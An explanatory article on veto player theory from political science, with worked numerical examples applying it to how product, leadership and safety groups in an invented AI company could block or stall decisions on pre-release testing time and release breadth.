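# Veto players and stalled decisions in organisations with safety, product and leadership groups

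## What a veto player is and who can block a decision

A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary before a policy can change. The idea comes from political science, which uses it to compare governments. A president who must sign a bill is a veto player, and so is each chamber of a parliament that must pass it. The idea also applies to any organisation in which one group needs another's consent to act, such as a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) and must decide when to release a new model. The company may have a product group that wants to release the model, a safety group that tests it for dangerous abilities and failures, and leaders who are responsible for both groups. The number of these groups that hold a veto, and what happens when they disagree, affect how fast the company decides, what it decides and how long its decisions last.

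*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy decision. Institutional veto players are named by a constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a coalition government, each of which can block a decision. A collective actor agrees by majority vote, so a committee normally counts as one veto player and its members don't have individual vetoes, unless the same majority always decides. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the example of a parliament with five parties of equal size. If any three can pass a law, no party has a veto, but once three of them form a lasting coalition, each of those three has one.

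Suppose product, leadership and safety groups must settle how many weeks of testing a model gets before release. The product group wants two weeks, leadership wants four and the safety group wants eight. Between any two numbers, each group prefers the one closer to its own choice, whether that number is too high or too low. If the number can change only when all three groups agree, each of them is a veto player.

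### Advisers, delayers and agenda setters

Many people can influence a decision without being able to block it. An advisory group has a right to be heard, but the people who decide can overrule it. If leadership must read the safety group's findings but may release the model two weeks later regardless of them, the safety group is an adviser, however respected it is. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has this kind of role, making recommendations to the company's leadership.

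The power to delay a decision is also not a veto. In Britain and Austria, the upper chamber of parliament can delay a bill but the lower chamber can eventually overrule it, so Tsebelis counts both countries as having a single chamber. The distinction is less clear when a company's groups disagree about how long to test a model, because delay is part of the dispute. A safety group that can postpone a release by at most two weeks gets two more weeks of testing, but it cannot stop the company from releasing an unsafe model.

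The veto players can change with the subject and the procedure. In Germany, only laws that concern federalism need the upper chamber's consent, so the country has two institutional veto players for those bills and one for others. In France, when President Mitterrand faced a parliament with a right-wing majority, the majority tried to legislate by government ordinance, and Mitterrand refused to sign. The majority then brought the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills, which, as Tsebelis explains, took away the president's veto. A company's safety group could similarly lose its veto if its signature were required only for a "launch" and the product group could call the release a "preview".

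An agenda setter chooses the proposal that the others must accept or reject. The term comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, a study of local referendums on public spending. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject, and nobody else may propose another. An ordinary veto player can only reject proposals, whereas the setter picks the option it likes best from those the others would accept. If nobody else may make a proposal, the setter also has a veto, because it can block any change by proposing nothing.

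### Formal and practical vetoes

A veto is formal if a written rule requires someone's approval, usually by signature. It is practical if the decision cannot go ahead without someone's cooperation, regardless of the rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, draws a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A chief executive may have the sole right to approve a release but know only what is in the safety group's two-page summary. The paper lists overload, urgency and having several superiors among the conditions that affect how much real authority subordinates have. All three are common in the weeks before a product launch.

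Control over staff, data or computing power can also give a group a veto. If the product group allocates the machines that the safety group uses for testing, the product group has a practical veto over longer testing, even if no document gives it a say. If only the safety group's staff know how to run a test that the release rules require, they can hold up the release by not finishing the test.

Formal vetoes inside a company are weaker than they look on paper. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. The boss can still delegate decisions informally, through an understanding that lasts because both sides have reason to keep it. On this view, if a chief executive granted a safety team its veto and could withdraw it, the veto is a promise, and its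 strength depends on what the chief executive would lose by breaking it. A veto held by a body above the chief executive, such as a board committee, does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

A threat to resign can also amount to a veto. Five parties shared power in the Italian governments of the 1980s, although two of them, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, had a majority of seats between them. Tsebelis counts the other three as veto players too, because a small partner that resigned over a serious disagreement would force the parties to form a new government. He concedes in the later article that a party that dislikes a policy but does not want to bring the government down is not a veto player on that policy. So the threat has to be credible, and the departure has to be damaging. A head of safety can stop a release by threatening to resign if the threat is sincere and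 the company would lose staff or public trust it needs, but not if it could find a replacement within a week.

A group with a formal veto may get nothing from it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) describes an opposition party whose votes a minority government needs. If the party accepts every bill it considers even slightly better than existing law, a government that controls the agenda can often pass the bill it wants, so the party's veto is not effective. If the party thinks that helping the government will lose it votes at the next election, it will demand more before it agrees, and its power grows.

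Explaining a decision by a practical veto is risky because such vetoes are easy to find after the event. Ganghof criticises a study of British pension reform for this. The government had made concessions although it faced few formal checks, and the study explained them by splitting the executive into separate players. Ministers may instead have learned that reform would cost more than they thought. It is safer to ask, before looking at the outcome, what would happen if a given group said no.

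### What happens without agreement

A veto stops a change, so its value depends on what happens without that change. Tsebelis usually calls this outcome the "status quo" but notes that "default solution" is more accurate, because failing to agree sometimes leaves things worse than they were before. A lapsed budget is one example.

International trade law shows how much the default matters. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), member countries could adopt a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing country could block it alone. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule. According to the WTO, members would now adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winning country, agreed to reject it. The legal literature, including *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, calls this "negative consensus". Unanimity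 was still required, but for rejecting a ruling rather than adopting it, so any one country could secure its adoption.

The same reversal is possible in a company that decides on releases and on the safety policy behind them.

| Rule | Result if the groups disagree | What one group can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model ships only if all three groups approve | The model stays unreleased | Hold the release |
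| The model ships on the planned date unless all three agree to stop it | The model ships | Force the release |
| The safety policy changes only if all three agree | The existing policy stays | Preserve the policy, strict or lax |
| The safety policy expires unless all three renew it | The policy lapses | End the policy |

A veto over releasing a model is a different power from a veto over changing the safety policy, and a group may have one without the other. A safety group that must approve each release but has no say over the policy can block a release today, but other groups can meanwhile rewrite the policy so that the next release doesn't need its approval. A safety group that can veto only policy changes can preserve a rule requiring eight weeks of testing, but it cannot stop leadership from deciding that a hurried set of tests satisfies the rule. If the existing policy is lax, a product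 group with a veto over policy changes can block every attempt to make it stricter.

The default also affects how much an agenda setter can get, and a stricter default can lead to less testing. Suppose the current rule in the invented company is ten weeks of testing, and only the product group can propose a change, which the others must accept or reject. Assume that an indifferent group says yes. The safety group wants eight weeks, so it will accept anything from six to ten, which is no further from eight than the current rule is. The product group proposes six. Now suppose the current rule is sixteen weeks. That is so far above what the safety group wants that it would accept anything down to no testing, so the product group can propose its own favourite, two weeks, and get it. Leadership, which wants four weeks, accepts both proposals.

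Romer and Rosenthal proved the general version for public budgets: the worse the fall-back is for voters, the more a setter who wants high spending can obtain from them. Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back on a very low budget or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fall-back was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Voters had the same right to reject a levy as before, but it was worth more to them because using it did them less harm.

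### Speed, direction and stability

Speed, direction and stability are separate properties of a decision, and a veto can affect each differently. Speed is the time between a proposal and a decision on it. Direction is which way the outcome moves, in the invented company towards more testing or less. Stability is how hard a decision is to change once it is in force. Tsebelis uses "policy stability" to mean that there is no potential for change, and measures it by the size of the winset, the set of alternatives that the veto players would accept in place of the status quo. A chief executive who decides alone can make fast but unstable decisions, such as settling on eight weeks of testing in an afternoon and going back to two the following month.

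Whether stability is good depends on what is stable. Tsebelis treats this as a tautology that people often ignore, since those who like the status quo will like the rules that protect it. When policies are hard to change, a sound safety policy is more likely to survive a quarter of poor sales, but a poor policy is also more likely to survive criticism.

A stalemate occurs when the veto players cannot agree on a change, so they make none or make one only after a long delay. If the current rule requires six weeks of testing, but the product group and leadership want less and the safety group wants more, every proposal leaves someone worse off. The six-week rule then stays in force although it is nobody's first choice. Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but circumstances change its effect, and it is slower and harder to notice than a stalemate. Six weeks may be ample for a model that answers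 questions but far too short for a later one that works unattended for days, so the requirement becomes weaker without anyone voting to weaken it.

A deliberate refusal differs from a stalemate, although the two can look the same from outside because both leave the model unreleased. If the safety group has the authority to reject a release, examines the test results and rejects it, the company has made a decision and the veto has worked as intended. The same is true if all three groups conclude that the model should not ship. In a stalemate, the groups settle nothing, whether or not they keep meeting, and the model stays unreleased by default. The surest way to tell the two apart is a dated record that gives the reason for the decision and what would change it. Without one, outsiders may mistake a stalemate for caution, and insiders have an incentive not to correct them.

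Each kind of evidence about veto players has its own strengths and limits. Formal models show what follows if groups have given preferences and obey a given rule, but not whether real groups have those preferences or obey that rule. In laboratory experiments, researchers assign the preferences and the rule, so they can trace a difference in results to the rule, though the volunteers have little at stake. Statistics on governments cover many decisions that mattered, but researchers have to estimate what each party wanted, often from rough left-right scores. Case histories can show who objected, when and on what grounds, but, as Ganghof points out, they are prone to circularity because historians tend to infer what people wanted from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Studies of companies and technical agencies come closer to the setting of an AI developer, but there are fewer cases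 and they differ more from one another. AI developers' written rules establish who has a formal veto, and their recorded release decisions show some of those vetoes in use, but a release that stalled without any announcement will not appear in either.

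## How the number and distance of veto players limit change

Political scientists usually analyse veto players with a spatial model, which treats policies as points on a line or a plane. Each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. Suppose the product group's ideal is two weeks of testing, leadership's is five and the safety group's is nine, and the rule changes only if all three agree. The possible changes then depend on how far apart the ideal points are and where the current rule lies relative to them.

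### The core and the winset on a line

If the current rule is seven weeks, the safety group refuses any shorter period because it is further from its ideal of nine, and the product group and leadership refuse any longer one because it is further from their ideals of two and five, so the result is a stalemate. The same holds for every rule from two weeks to nine, because a cut would hurt the safety group and an increase would hurt the product group. This range is the unanimity core, the set of policies that the players cannot change without making at least one of them worse off. When policies lie on a line, the core always runs from the lowest ideal to the highest.

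Outside the core, change is possible. Suppose a cautious former chief executive left behind a rule of twelve weeks, which all three groups consider too long. Twelve is three weeks above the safety group's ideal, so that group accepts anything within three weeks of nine, which means six to twelve. The other two groups dislike the rule more and would accept anything from no testing to twelve weeks. The winset, the changes that all three groups would accept, therefore runs from six to twelve. (At exactly six weeks the safety group is indifferent, and an indifferent group again says yes.)

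In general, if the current rule is *q* weeks and the highest ideal is *H*, with *q* above *H*, the winset runs from 2*H* − *q* to *q*. The other ideals do not affect the winset, because the player closest to the current rule is the hardest to satisfy. If *q* is below the lowest ideal *L*, the winset runs from *q* to 2*L* − *q*.

These numbers are based on the assumption that a week too little bothers a group as much as a week too much, which Tsebelis concedes is a simplification. If each missing week bothered the safety group twice as much as each extra one, it would reject replacing twelve weeks with anything below seven and a half. The core would still run from two to nine weeks, since that holds as long as each group likes a policy less the further it is from the group's ideal in either direction.

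A small winset makes large changes impossible, and it can also prevent small ones if changing a rule takes effort. Suppose each group considers the effort of rewriting the rule as bad as having a rule one week away from its ideal. The safety group's ideal is nine weeks, so it would gain at most one week by replacing a ten-week rule, and the effort of rewriting would cancel that gain. The ten-week rule therefore stays in place, although all three groups would prefer a nine-week rule.

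When several groups hold vetoes, opinions can change a lot while policy stays the same. Suppose the rule is seven weeks and, after a bad launch, the product group wants eight weeks instead of two. Leadership still wants five, so the core now runs from five to nine weeks and still includes the seven-week rule.

### What the agenda setter gains

When the winset contains many policies, the result depends on which group is the agenda setter. The table shows what each group would propose in that role.

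| Current rule (weeks) | Winset | Product proposes | Leadership proposes | Safety proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | Empty | No change | No change | No change |
| 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 to 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 16 | 2 to 16 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

If the current rule is twelve weeks of testing, the product group would like to cut it to two but can get only six when it makes the proposal. When the safety group makes the proposal, it gets its ideal of nine. Control of the agenda therefore changes the outcome by three weeks. The difference is seven weeks if the current rule is sixteen, one week if it is ten and zero if it is seven. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) states more generally that the harder a policy is to change, the less it matters who sets the agenda.

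The arithmetic is the same in the budget referendums that Romer and Rosenthal modelled. If voters prefer whichever budget is closer to their ideal, a setter who needs half the votes can pass a budget as far above the median voter's ideal as the fall-back is below it. With a median ideal of $50 million, the setter can pass a budget of up to $60 million if the fall-back is $40 million, and up to $80 million if it is $20 million. If the fall-back is above the median, no larger budget can pass.

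Romer and Rosenthal examined "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal then before the US Congress to cut waste by making federal programmes justify all their spending from zero every five years. They concluded that a fall-back of zero strengthens an agency that writes its own budget proposal, if Congress would never let the programme disappear. A testing rule that expires each year could similarly strengthen the group that drafts its renewal. If the rule lapses to no testing unless all three groups renew it, and the safety group drafts the renewal, the product group will accept up to four weeks of testing. If the rule lapsed to one week instead, the product group would accept no more than three.

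These results depend on the offer being final. Romer and Rosenthal analysed a single vote by people who know what each option would lead to, and left repeated votes and coalition-building for later work. In a company, a safety group that rejects six weeks of testing in March can expect another proposal in April. Six weeks is then the shortest testing period the product group could hope to get, and the actual result may be closer to nine.

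### Adding a veto player

Suppose the company also gives a veto to its legal group, whose ideal is six weeks. If the current rule is twelve weeks, the legal group accepts anything from zero to twelve, which includes everything the others accept. The winset therefore remains six to twelve, and the core remains two to nine. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for cases like this, where an added veto player changes nothing because its preferences lie within the range of those already there.

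Tsebelis proved that the rule holds for any number of issues. Suppose the existing players all prefer some proposal to the status quo. On a plane, the line midway between the two policies, at right angles to the path joining them, separates the points closer to the proposal from those closer to the status quo. The existing players' ideals are all on the proposal's side. A new player whose ideal lies among theirs must be on that side too, so it also prefers the proposal.

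By the same reasoning, leadership's veto is redundant in the original example, because its preferred five weeks lies between the other groups' two and nine. Removing the veto wouldn't change which rules could pass or which would be stuck. Leadership's influence comes from its other powers, such as making proposals or deciding which groups have a veto. But a redundant veto can start to matter when other players change their minds. When the product group came to want eight weeks, only leadership's veto prevented an increase from seven.

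Groups with the same goals may still want different policies, so it is easy to assume wrongly that one absorbs another. Tsebelis expects governing parties to absorb constitutional courts because the parties choose the judges. Ganghof offers German tax law as a counterexample. Parties and judges agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but the parties usually favoured unequal rates because they also had budgets and elections to consider. The Constitutional Court did not face those pressures and became an important veto player. Similarly, a company's lawyers may want a successful launch as much as anyone and still insist on eleven weeks because they have to defend the company in court.

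A group outside the existing range has a much larger effect. Suppose the company gives a veto to a security group that wants eleven weeks, while the current rule is twelve. The security group accepts only ten to twelve weeks, so the winset shrinks from six weeks wide to two. The core expands to cover two to eleven weeks. If the product group makes the proposal, it now gets ten weeks instead of six. The safety group prefers ten to six, but it can no longer get its ideal of nine, even when it makes the proposal.

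These examples illustrate Tsebelis's claims about number and distance. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because if four groups accept a proposal, any three of them also accept it. Moving a player further from the others along the same line cannot enlarge the winset either. A review of Tsebelis's book from the Independent Institute traces the point about number back to *The Calculus of Consent*, which the economists Buchanan and Tullock published in 1962.

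Counting vetoes can therefore mislead about how hard change will be. Five groups that all want eight or nine weeks could easily agree to lengthen a seven-week rule, but two groups that want two weeks and nine weeks could not agree on any change to it. France had a coalition of only two parties from 1981 to 1984, the Socialists and the Communists, but they were so far apart on economic policy that, in Tsebelis's account, the Socialists had to get rid of the Communists before they could introduce an austerity programme.

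Several veto players whose ideals are far apart are enough to keep most policies in place, but having few veto players doesn't guarantee change. A chief executive who decides alone will keep the seven-week rule if they like it.

### Two questions at once

Companies seldom decide on testing time alone. Suppose the groups must also decide the breadth of the model's release, on a scale from 0 (company staff only) to 10 (anyone who wants it). The product group's ideal is two weeks of testing and a breadth of 9, leadership's is five weeks and a breadth of 5, and the safety group's is nine weeks and a breadth of 2. Each policy is a point on a plane. A group prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal in a straight line, so one week matters as much to it as one point of breadth.

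Each group accepts any policy inside a circle that is centred on its ideal and passes through the status quo. The winset is the area where all three circles overlap, and the core is the triangle with the three ideals at its corners. If the status quo is outside the triangle, moving to the nearest point of the triangle brings policy closer to all three ideals. If the status quo is inside the triangle, every move takes policy further from at least one ideal.

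Suppose the current rule is eight weeks of testing followed by a release at breadth 8. If the groups decide testing and access separately, they cannot change either one, because the safety group refuses less testing or wider access and the product group refuses more testing or narrower access. But all three groups would accept a package of six weeks and a breadth of 6. The distance from the group's ideal falls from about 6.1 to 5 for both the product and safety groups, and from about 4.2 to 1.4 for leadership. The product group gives up some customers for an earlier launch, and the safety group gives up two weeks of testing for a smaller audience. If one committee controls testing and another controls access, neither can make this exchange, so both may stall.

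### Divided groups

So far each group has acted like one person, but the members of a safety group may disagree. If the group decides by majority and the only question is testing time, it still accepts exactly what its middle member would accept. For example, if three members want seven, nine and thirteen weeks, the group accepts whatever the member who wants nine would accept.

When a decision involves two questions, different majorities can form within a group, and some of them will support changes that a united group would refuse. Suppose the current rule is nine weeks and a breadth of 2, exactly what the safety group wants on average. One member wants seven weeks and a breadth of 2. The other two both want ten weeks, but one wants a breadth of 0 and the other a breadth of 4. Someone proposes eight and a half weeks and a breadth of 2.5. The member who wants seven weeks prefers this to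 the current rule, and so does the member who wants a breadth of 4, for whom wider access outweighs the lost half-week. They outvote the third member. The product group and leadership also prefer the proposal, so it passes. A safety group whose members all wanted nine weeks and a breadth of 2 would have blocked it.

Tsebelis's third claim is that policy is more stable when groups that act as single veto players are more cohesive, meaning that their members have more similar preferences. The yolk measures how divided a group is. It is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members so that neither side has a majority by itself. If the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its centre, any policy that a majority would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. For a single person, *r* is zero. The formula limits how far a divided group might move,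 but it does not guarantee that the group will accept a particular change.

Tsebelis distinguishes a group's cohesion from its discipline, which is its leaders' ability to control how members vote after an internal discussion. A divided group with strong discipline can act as one person if it settles its position before negotiations begin, which leaves other groups less room to find a majority among its members. More deals can pass if the heads of the groups negotiate first and then take the deal to their members. A head of safety who is closer to the product group's views than the safety staff are will therefore tend to prefer negotiating first. A head who is stricter than the staff will prefer to have them vote on a position beforehand and go into the talks bound by it.

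The effect of cohesion reverses if a group needs more than a simple majority to act. Tsebelis shows that a group whose members are more alike can then accept more changes. Had all three members of the divided safety group needed to agree, the one who wanted a breadth of 0 would have blocked the change. Tsebelis also describes what happened when the European Community relaxed its rule. Until the late 1980s, its governments made most joint decisions unanimously, so each had a veto. After they accepted qualified majority voting in the Single European Act, they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years.

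Absences can create unintended vetoes. If a rule requires yes votes from a majority of all members and a third are away, a proposal needs the support of about three quarters of those present. On a nine-person review board that requires five yes votes, four absences give every remaining member a veto.

### Vetoes that others can override

Some vetoes can be overcome by a large enough majority. In the United States, two thirds of each chamber of Congress can override the president's veto, and three fifths of the Senate can end a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate to prevent a vote. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Krehbiel argues that the decisive legislators are those whose votes complete these larger majorities. In his model, as described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the median legislator first proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The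 senator whose vote would end a filibuster then decides whether the bill can proceed. Finally, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto.

In a simplified model with only the Senate, the 100 members are ordered from left to right and the president is on the far left. A bill that moves policy to the left needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, so it needs the support of the 60th senator from the left. A bill that moves policy to the right needs 67 votes to override the president's veto, so it needs the support of the 34th senator from the left. Any policy between those two senators' preferred policies stays in place, and this range is called the gridlock interval. It corresponds to the unanimity core, with pivotal legislators in place of veto players. The interval exists even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, so Krehbiel does not blame gridlock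 on divided government.

The same calculation applies to a company's board. Suppose nine directors want one, two, three and so on up to nine weeks of testing. They decide by majority, but the chief executive, who wants one week, may refuse any change. If that refusal is final, every rule from one week to five is stuck, because the chief executive blocks increases and no majority of directors supports cuts. If six directors can override the refusal, they can lengthen any rule shorter than four weeks, and only rules from four to five weeks remain stuck. If five directors can override it, only a rule of five weeks, the median director's ideal, remains stuck.

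### The problem of knowing preferences

All these calculations require the players' ideals, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst who infers the ideals from the survival of a seven-week rule can make the model fit any outcome, which is the circularity Ganghof warns of.

Ganghof also argues that policy preferences are seldom basic. People want results, such as economic growth, and positions, such as a seat in government, and they judge policies by what they believe those policies will do. After the United States cut income tax rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, although in principle they opposed lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis attributed the size of the cuts to the freedom of single-party governments to act. Ganghof asks why these governments wanted to cut taxes at all, and suggests that finance ministers had changed their minds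 about the effects of high rates. Australia's Senate could have blocked the cuts but did not. If events can change the beliefs of every party in a coalition at once, the number of parties may stop mattering.

Testing can change beliefs in the same way. A four-week rule is stuck if the product group wants two weeks, leadership five and the safety group nine. Suppose outsiders then find a serious fault that a longer test would have caught, and the product group now wants six weeks. All three groups now want more than four weeks. Leadership's ideal of five is the lowest, so they will all accept an increase to as much as six, and the rule changes even though every group still has its veto.

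Groups may also demand more than a slight improvement, or accept a policy they like less than the status quo. Ganghof measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the largest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance of the status quo from that ideal. In the basic model the ratio is one. If the current rule is twelve weeks and the safety group's ratio is 0.6, it accepts only policies within 1.8 weeks of its ideal of nine, so the shortest rule the product group can obtain is 7.2 weeks. A group that wants to seem cooperative may have a ratio above one. If the current rule is seven weeks and the safety group's ratio is 1.5, it will accept a cut to six, even though seven lies inside the core.

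Ganghof doubts that statistical tests can settle whether veto player theory is right. Researchers often measure what parties want by having experts rate them on a scale from left to right, but these ratings are a poor guide to what a party wants on a specific law. Because researchers could blame the ratings if a test failed, he doubts that a successful test confirms much. He concludes that the theory may work better as a framework for asking questions than as a set of testable predictions.

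Defenders can accept much of this. *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change* (Tsebelis, König and Debus, 2010), a later review, bases the analysis on the actors' institutional power, their preferences and the location of the status quo. A researcher who establishes all three independently of the outcome can still make a testable prediction. Doing so may be easier in a company than in a parliament, since each group can write down how much testing it wants, and why, before the results arrive. But groups have an incentive to exaggerate. If the current rule is twelve weeks of testing and the safety group convinces everyone that it wants eleven instead of nine, the shortest period the product group can expect it to accept rises from six weeks to ten.

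### Side payments and package deals

The model also assumes that players cannot compensate one another. Suppose the rule is seven weeks, the safety group wants nine and the product group wants five. The safety group would refuse a cut to five, which would leave it four weeks from its ideal instead of two. But the product group might offer it computing power or six more testers. If the safety group values the offer more than the two weeks it would lose, and the product group values an earlier release more than what it gives up, the groups could agree on a change that the model rules out.

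Groups that care about different things can trade without a separate payment. In the earlier choice of testing time and access, a rule of five and a half weeks and a breadth of 5.5 is exactly midway between the product group's ideal and the safety group's, so no change from it can pass if both groups weigh the two questions equally. But if a week matters three times as much to the product group as a point of breadth, and the reverse is true of the safety group, cutting both numbers by one benefits both groups, because each gains on the question it cares about more and loses on the other. Leadership, which wants five weeks and a breadth of 5, is as far from its ideal as before and can agree. As Ganghof notes, even a large number of veto players could easily change policy if they cared about different questions, so the model's general results depend on ruling such cases out.

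Tsebelis replies that such deals do happen, but that a theory allowing for all of them would make almost any outcome acceptable to the players and systematic analysis impossible. This justifies leaving trades out of a general theory, but not ignoring them when analysing a particular company. Groups under one chief executive share a budget, staff and computers, so they have more to exchange than two rival parties, and leadership can offer compensation that neither group could. The core then shows which changes need a trade, and the distances show how much the losing group would have to receive.

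A trade also has to be enforceable. If the safety group agrees to five weeks of testing today in return for six testers next quarter, the product group gets its release before the safety group gets its staff. Leadership could cut the hiring budget in the meantime, and the safety group cannot recover the two weeks of testing it gave up once customers have the model. A safety group that expects this will refuse a deal that would have left both sides better off, or insist on getting the testers first.

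## Why agreement is delayed and rules drift

The spatial model identifies the changes that every veto player would accept, but it leaves out time. Groups that could agree today may hold out for months because each hopes for better terms or fears that an agreement will leave it worse off later. Meanwhile, the rule they are arguing about may stop working as it once did. Theorists explain both problems with models in which the players look ahead and circumstances change.

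### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose the product and safety groups agree that a new model needs a monitoring system before release, but each wants the other to supply the engineers. The release is delayed until one of them gives in. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side is worse off for every week it holds out but wins if the other gives in first. Biologists first used this idea to study conflicts between animals.

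*Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) sets out the simplest version, in which each side knows what the dispute is worth to the other. Each side loses *c* for every week of delay, and winning is worth *V* more than giving in. Neither side can plan to quit on a fixed later date, because it would be certain to lose and would do better to quit at once. If both sides fight, each must give in at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and waiting. A side that waits for a short time d*t* loses *c* d*t*, but if the other side gives in at rate *λ*, it has a chance *λ* d*t* of gaining *V*. The loss and the expected gain are equal when *λ* = *c*/*V*.

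Since either side may give in, the dispute ends at rate 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) on average. If *V* is 8 and *c* is 1, the average delay is four weeks, and about one dispute in twenty lasts longer than twelve. Each group has an even chance of winning 8, which is worth 4 on average, but it also loses an average of 4 by waiting, so the delay cancels the expected gain. If they had tossed a coin on the first day, each would have been 4 better off on average.

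If a third group could also supply the engineers on its own, each group has two others to wait for, and the average delay rises from four weeks to five and a third.

The simple model has other solutions, including one in which a group gives in immediately because it expects the other never to do so. The model also predicts that when the stakes differ, the group with more to gain gives in faster. If winning is worth 5 to the safety group and 10 to the product group, the product group gives in at twice the safety group's rate, because each group's rate must keep the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. Levin finds this strange and suggests that an immediate concession by the side with less to gain may be more realistic.

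People seldom know exactly how much a delay hurts the other side. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, used this uncertainty to explain why governments let deficits and inflation continue after everyone agrees that taxes must rise. In their model, two groups dispute who will pay. The group that gives in pays a predetermined share of the new taxes, which is more than half, and each group knows only its own losses from the delay. At first each holds out because the other may be suffering badly and about to yield. As time passes, each learns that the other is suffering less than it had hoped. A group gives in when its loss from waiting a moment longer equals the chance that the other will yield in that moment, multiplied by what it would gain if the other did. The group that suffers most from the delay therefore gives in first.

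In this model, groups agree sooner when delay hurts them more, so a country that protects people from inflation by linking wages to prices may put off reform for longer. They also agree sooner when the burden is divided more equally, and they agree at once if each side will pay exactly half. If everybody knows which group suffers most from delay, that group has no reason to hold out.

Alesina and Drazen also observe that reforms often follow a shift in political power and need not contain anything new. After the political right had consolidated its power in France, the prime minister, Poincaré, ended the country's crisis in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924. Israel's successful programme of July 1985 included many measures that the government had earlier rejected. These cases fit the model but do not test it independently, because Alesina and Drazen chose them to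 motivate it.

Theorists disagree about whether wars of attrition produce long delays. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) adds to the model either a distant time limit or a small chance that a side is unable to give in. Either addition leaves a single solution, in which the side that looks weaker at the start almost always quits immediately, even if it privately cares more about winning. A group would then benefit from looking stubborn, and long disputes would need another explanation unless the two sides looked about equally strong. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that the unmodified game has infinitely many solutions when both sides draw their private stakes from the same distribution. Adding a chance that a side never gives in singles out one solution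 only if there is an upper limit to what winning could be worth. The formula *V*/(2*c*) is therefore useful for seeing what lengthens a dispute, but not for predicting when a particular one will end.

Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful in a company. The groups can usually split the burden, for example by supplying three engineers each, whereas in the model one side must accept the worse share. The company also has a chief executive who can end the dispute. Alesina and Drazen point out that a single decision-maker who will bear the burden anyway has no reason to wait, and a chief executive who loses sales every week has similarly little reason.

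The prospect of a ruling can nevertheless prolong a dispute. Suppose the chief executive will decide after three weeks and seems equally likely to favour either group. A group loses 3 by holding out until then but gains 4 on average from the ruling, so neither gives in and the dispute lasts the full three weeks. The chief executive could avoid the delay by ruling on the first day, or by announcing in advance which group would lose.

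### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default

Groups may also reject a change that all of them currently want. Suppose the rule is six weeks of testing, and the product group, leadership and the safety group normally want two, five and nine weeks. A security flaw in the company's existing model then leaves customers exposed until its replacement ships. For the next three months, all three groups would prefer four weeks of testing. But a new rule stays in force until all three agree to change it, and after the emergency the product group will refuse to go back to six weeks. The four-week rule would suit the safety group for three months, then leave it with less testing than it wants for perhaps two years, so it votes against the cut.

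Dziuda and Loeper (2011) analysed a general form of this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their basic model, two players choose repeatedly between two policies. Their preferences shift between periods, both must agree to any change, and the latest decision remains the default until they change it. A player who expects to want the current default again later will therefore give it up only if the immediate gain is large enough.

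In one numerical example, two players' preferences conflict 34% of the time, but their votes conflict 77% of the time. Both players prefer the same policy on average, yet the less enthusiastic player defends the other policy. The default matters only when the players disagree, and in those cases the less enthusiastic player wants the other policy.

The behaviour reinforces itself because players who expect more refusals also expect any default to last longer, so they defend their preferred default more stubbornly and refuse more often. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that even players with very similar preferences may never reach an agreement if they care enough about the future. Requiring more players to consent can make this worse, because disagreement becomes more likely and each player then has more reason to defend its preferred default.

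A rule designed to favour strict policies can make them less common for the same reason. In another example from the 2011 paper, three players choose between two policies, which can stand for lax and strict testing. Under simple majority voting, the lax policy is in force 69% of the time. Suppose two votes are still enough to adopt the strict policy, but all three are needed to abandon it. If the players considered each decision in isolation, the lax policy's share would fall to 55%. When they look ahead, it rises to 99.96%, because the player whose vote is needed to adopt the strict policy fears being unable to get rid of it. If a company makes its safety rules easy to tighten but very hard to relax, its groups could therefore fail to agree on tightening them.

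A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the decision-makers renew it. This removes the reason for refusing, because agreeing today no longer changes tomorrow's default. The safety group can accept four weeks of testing for the next three months if the requirement then returns automatically to six weeks. Dziuda and Loeper count 24 American states whose laws automatically close certain public bodies unless legislators act, and note that Britain's Parliament has to vote on income tax again every year.

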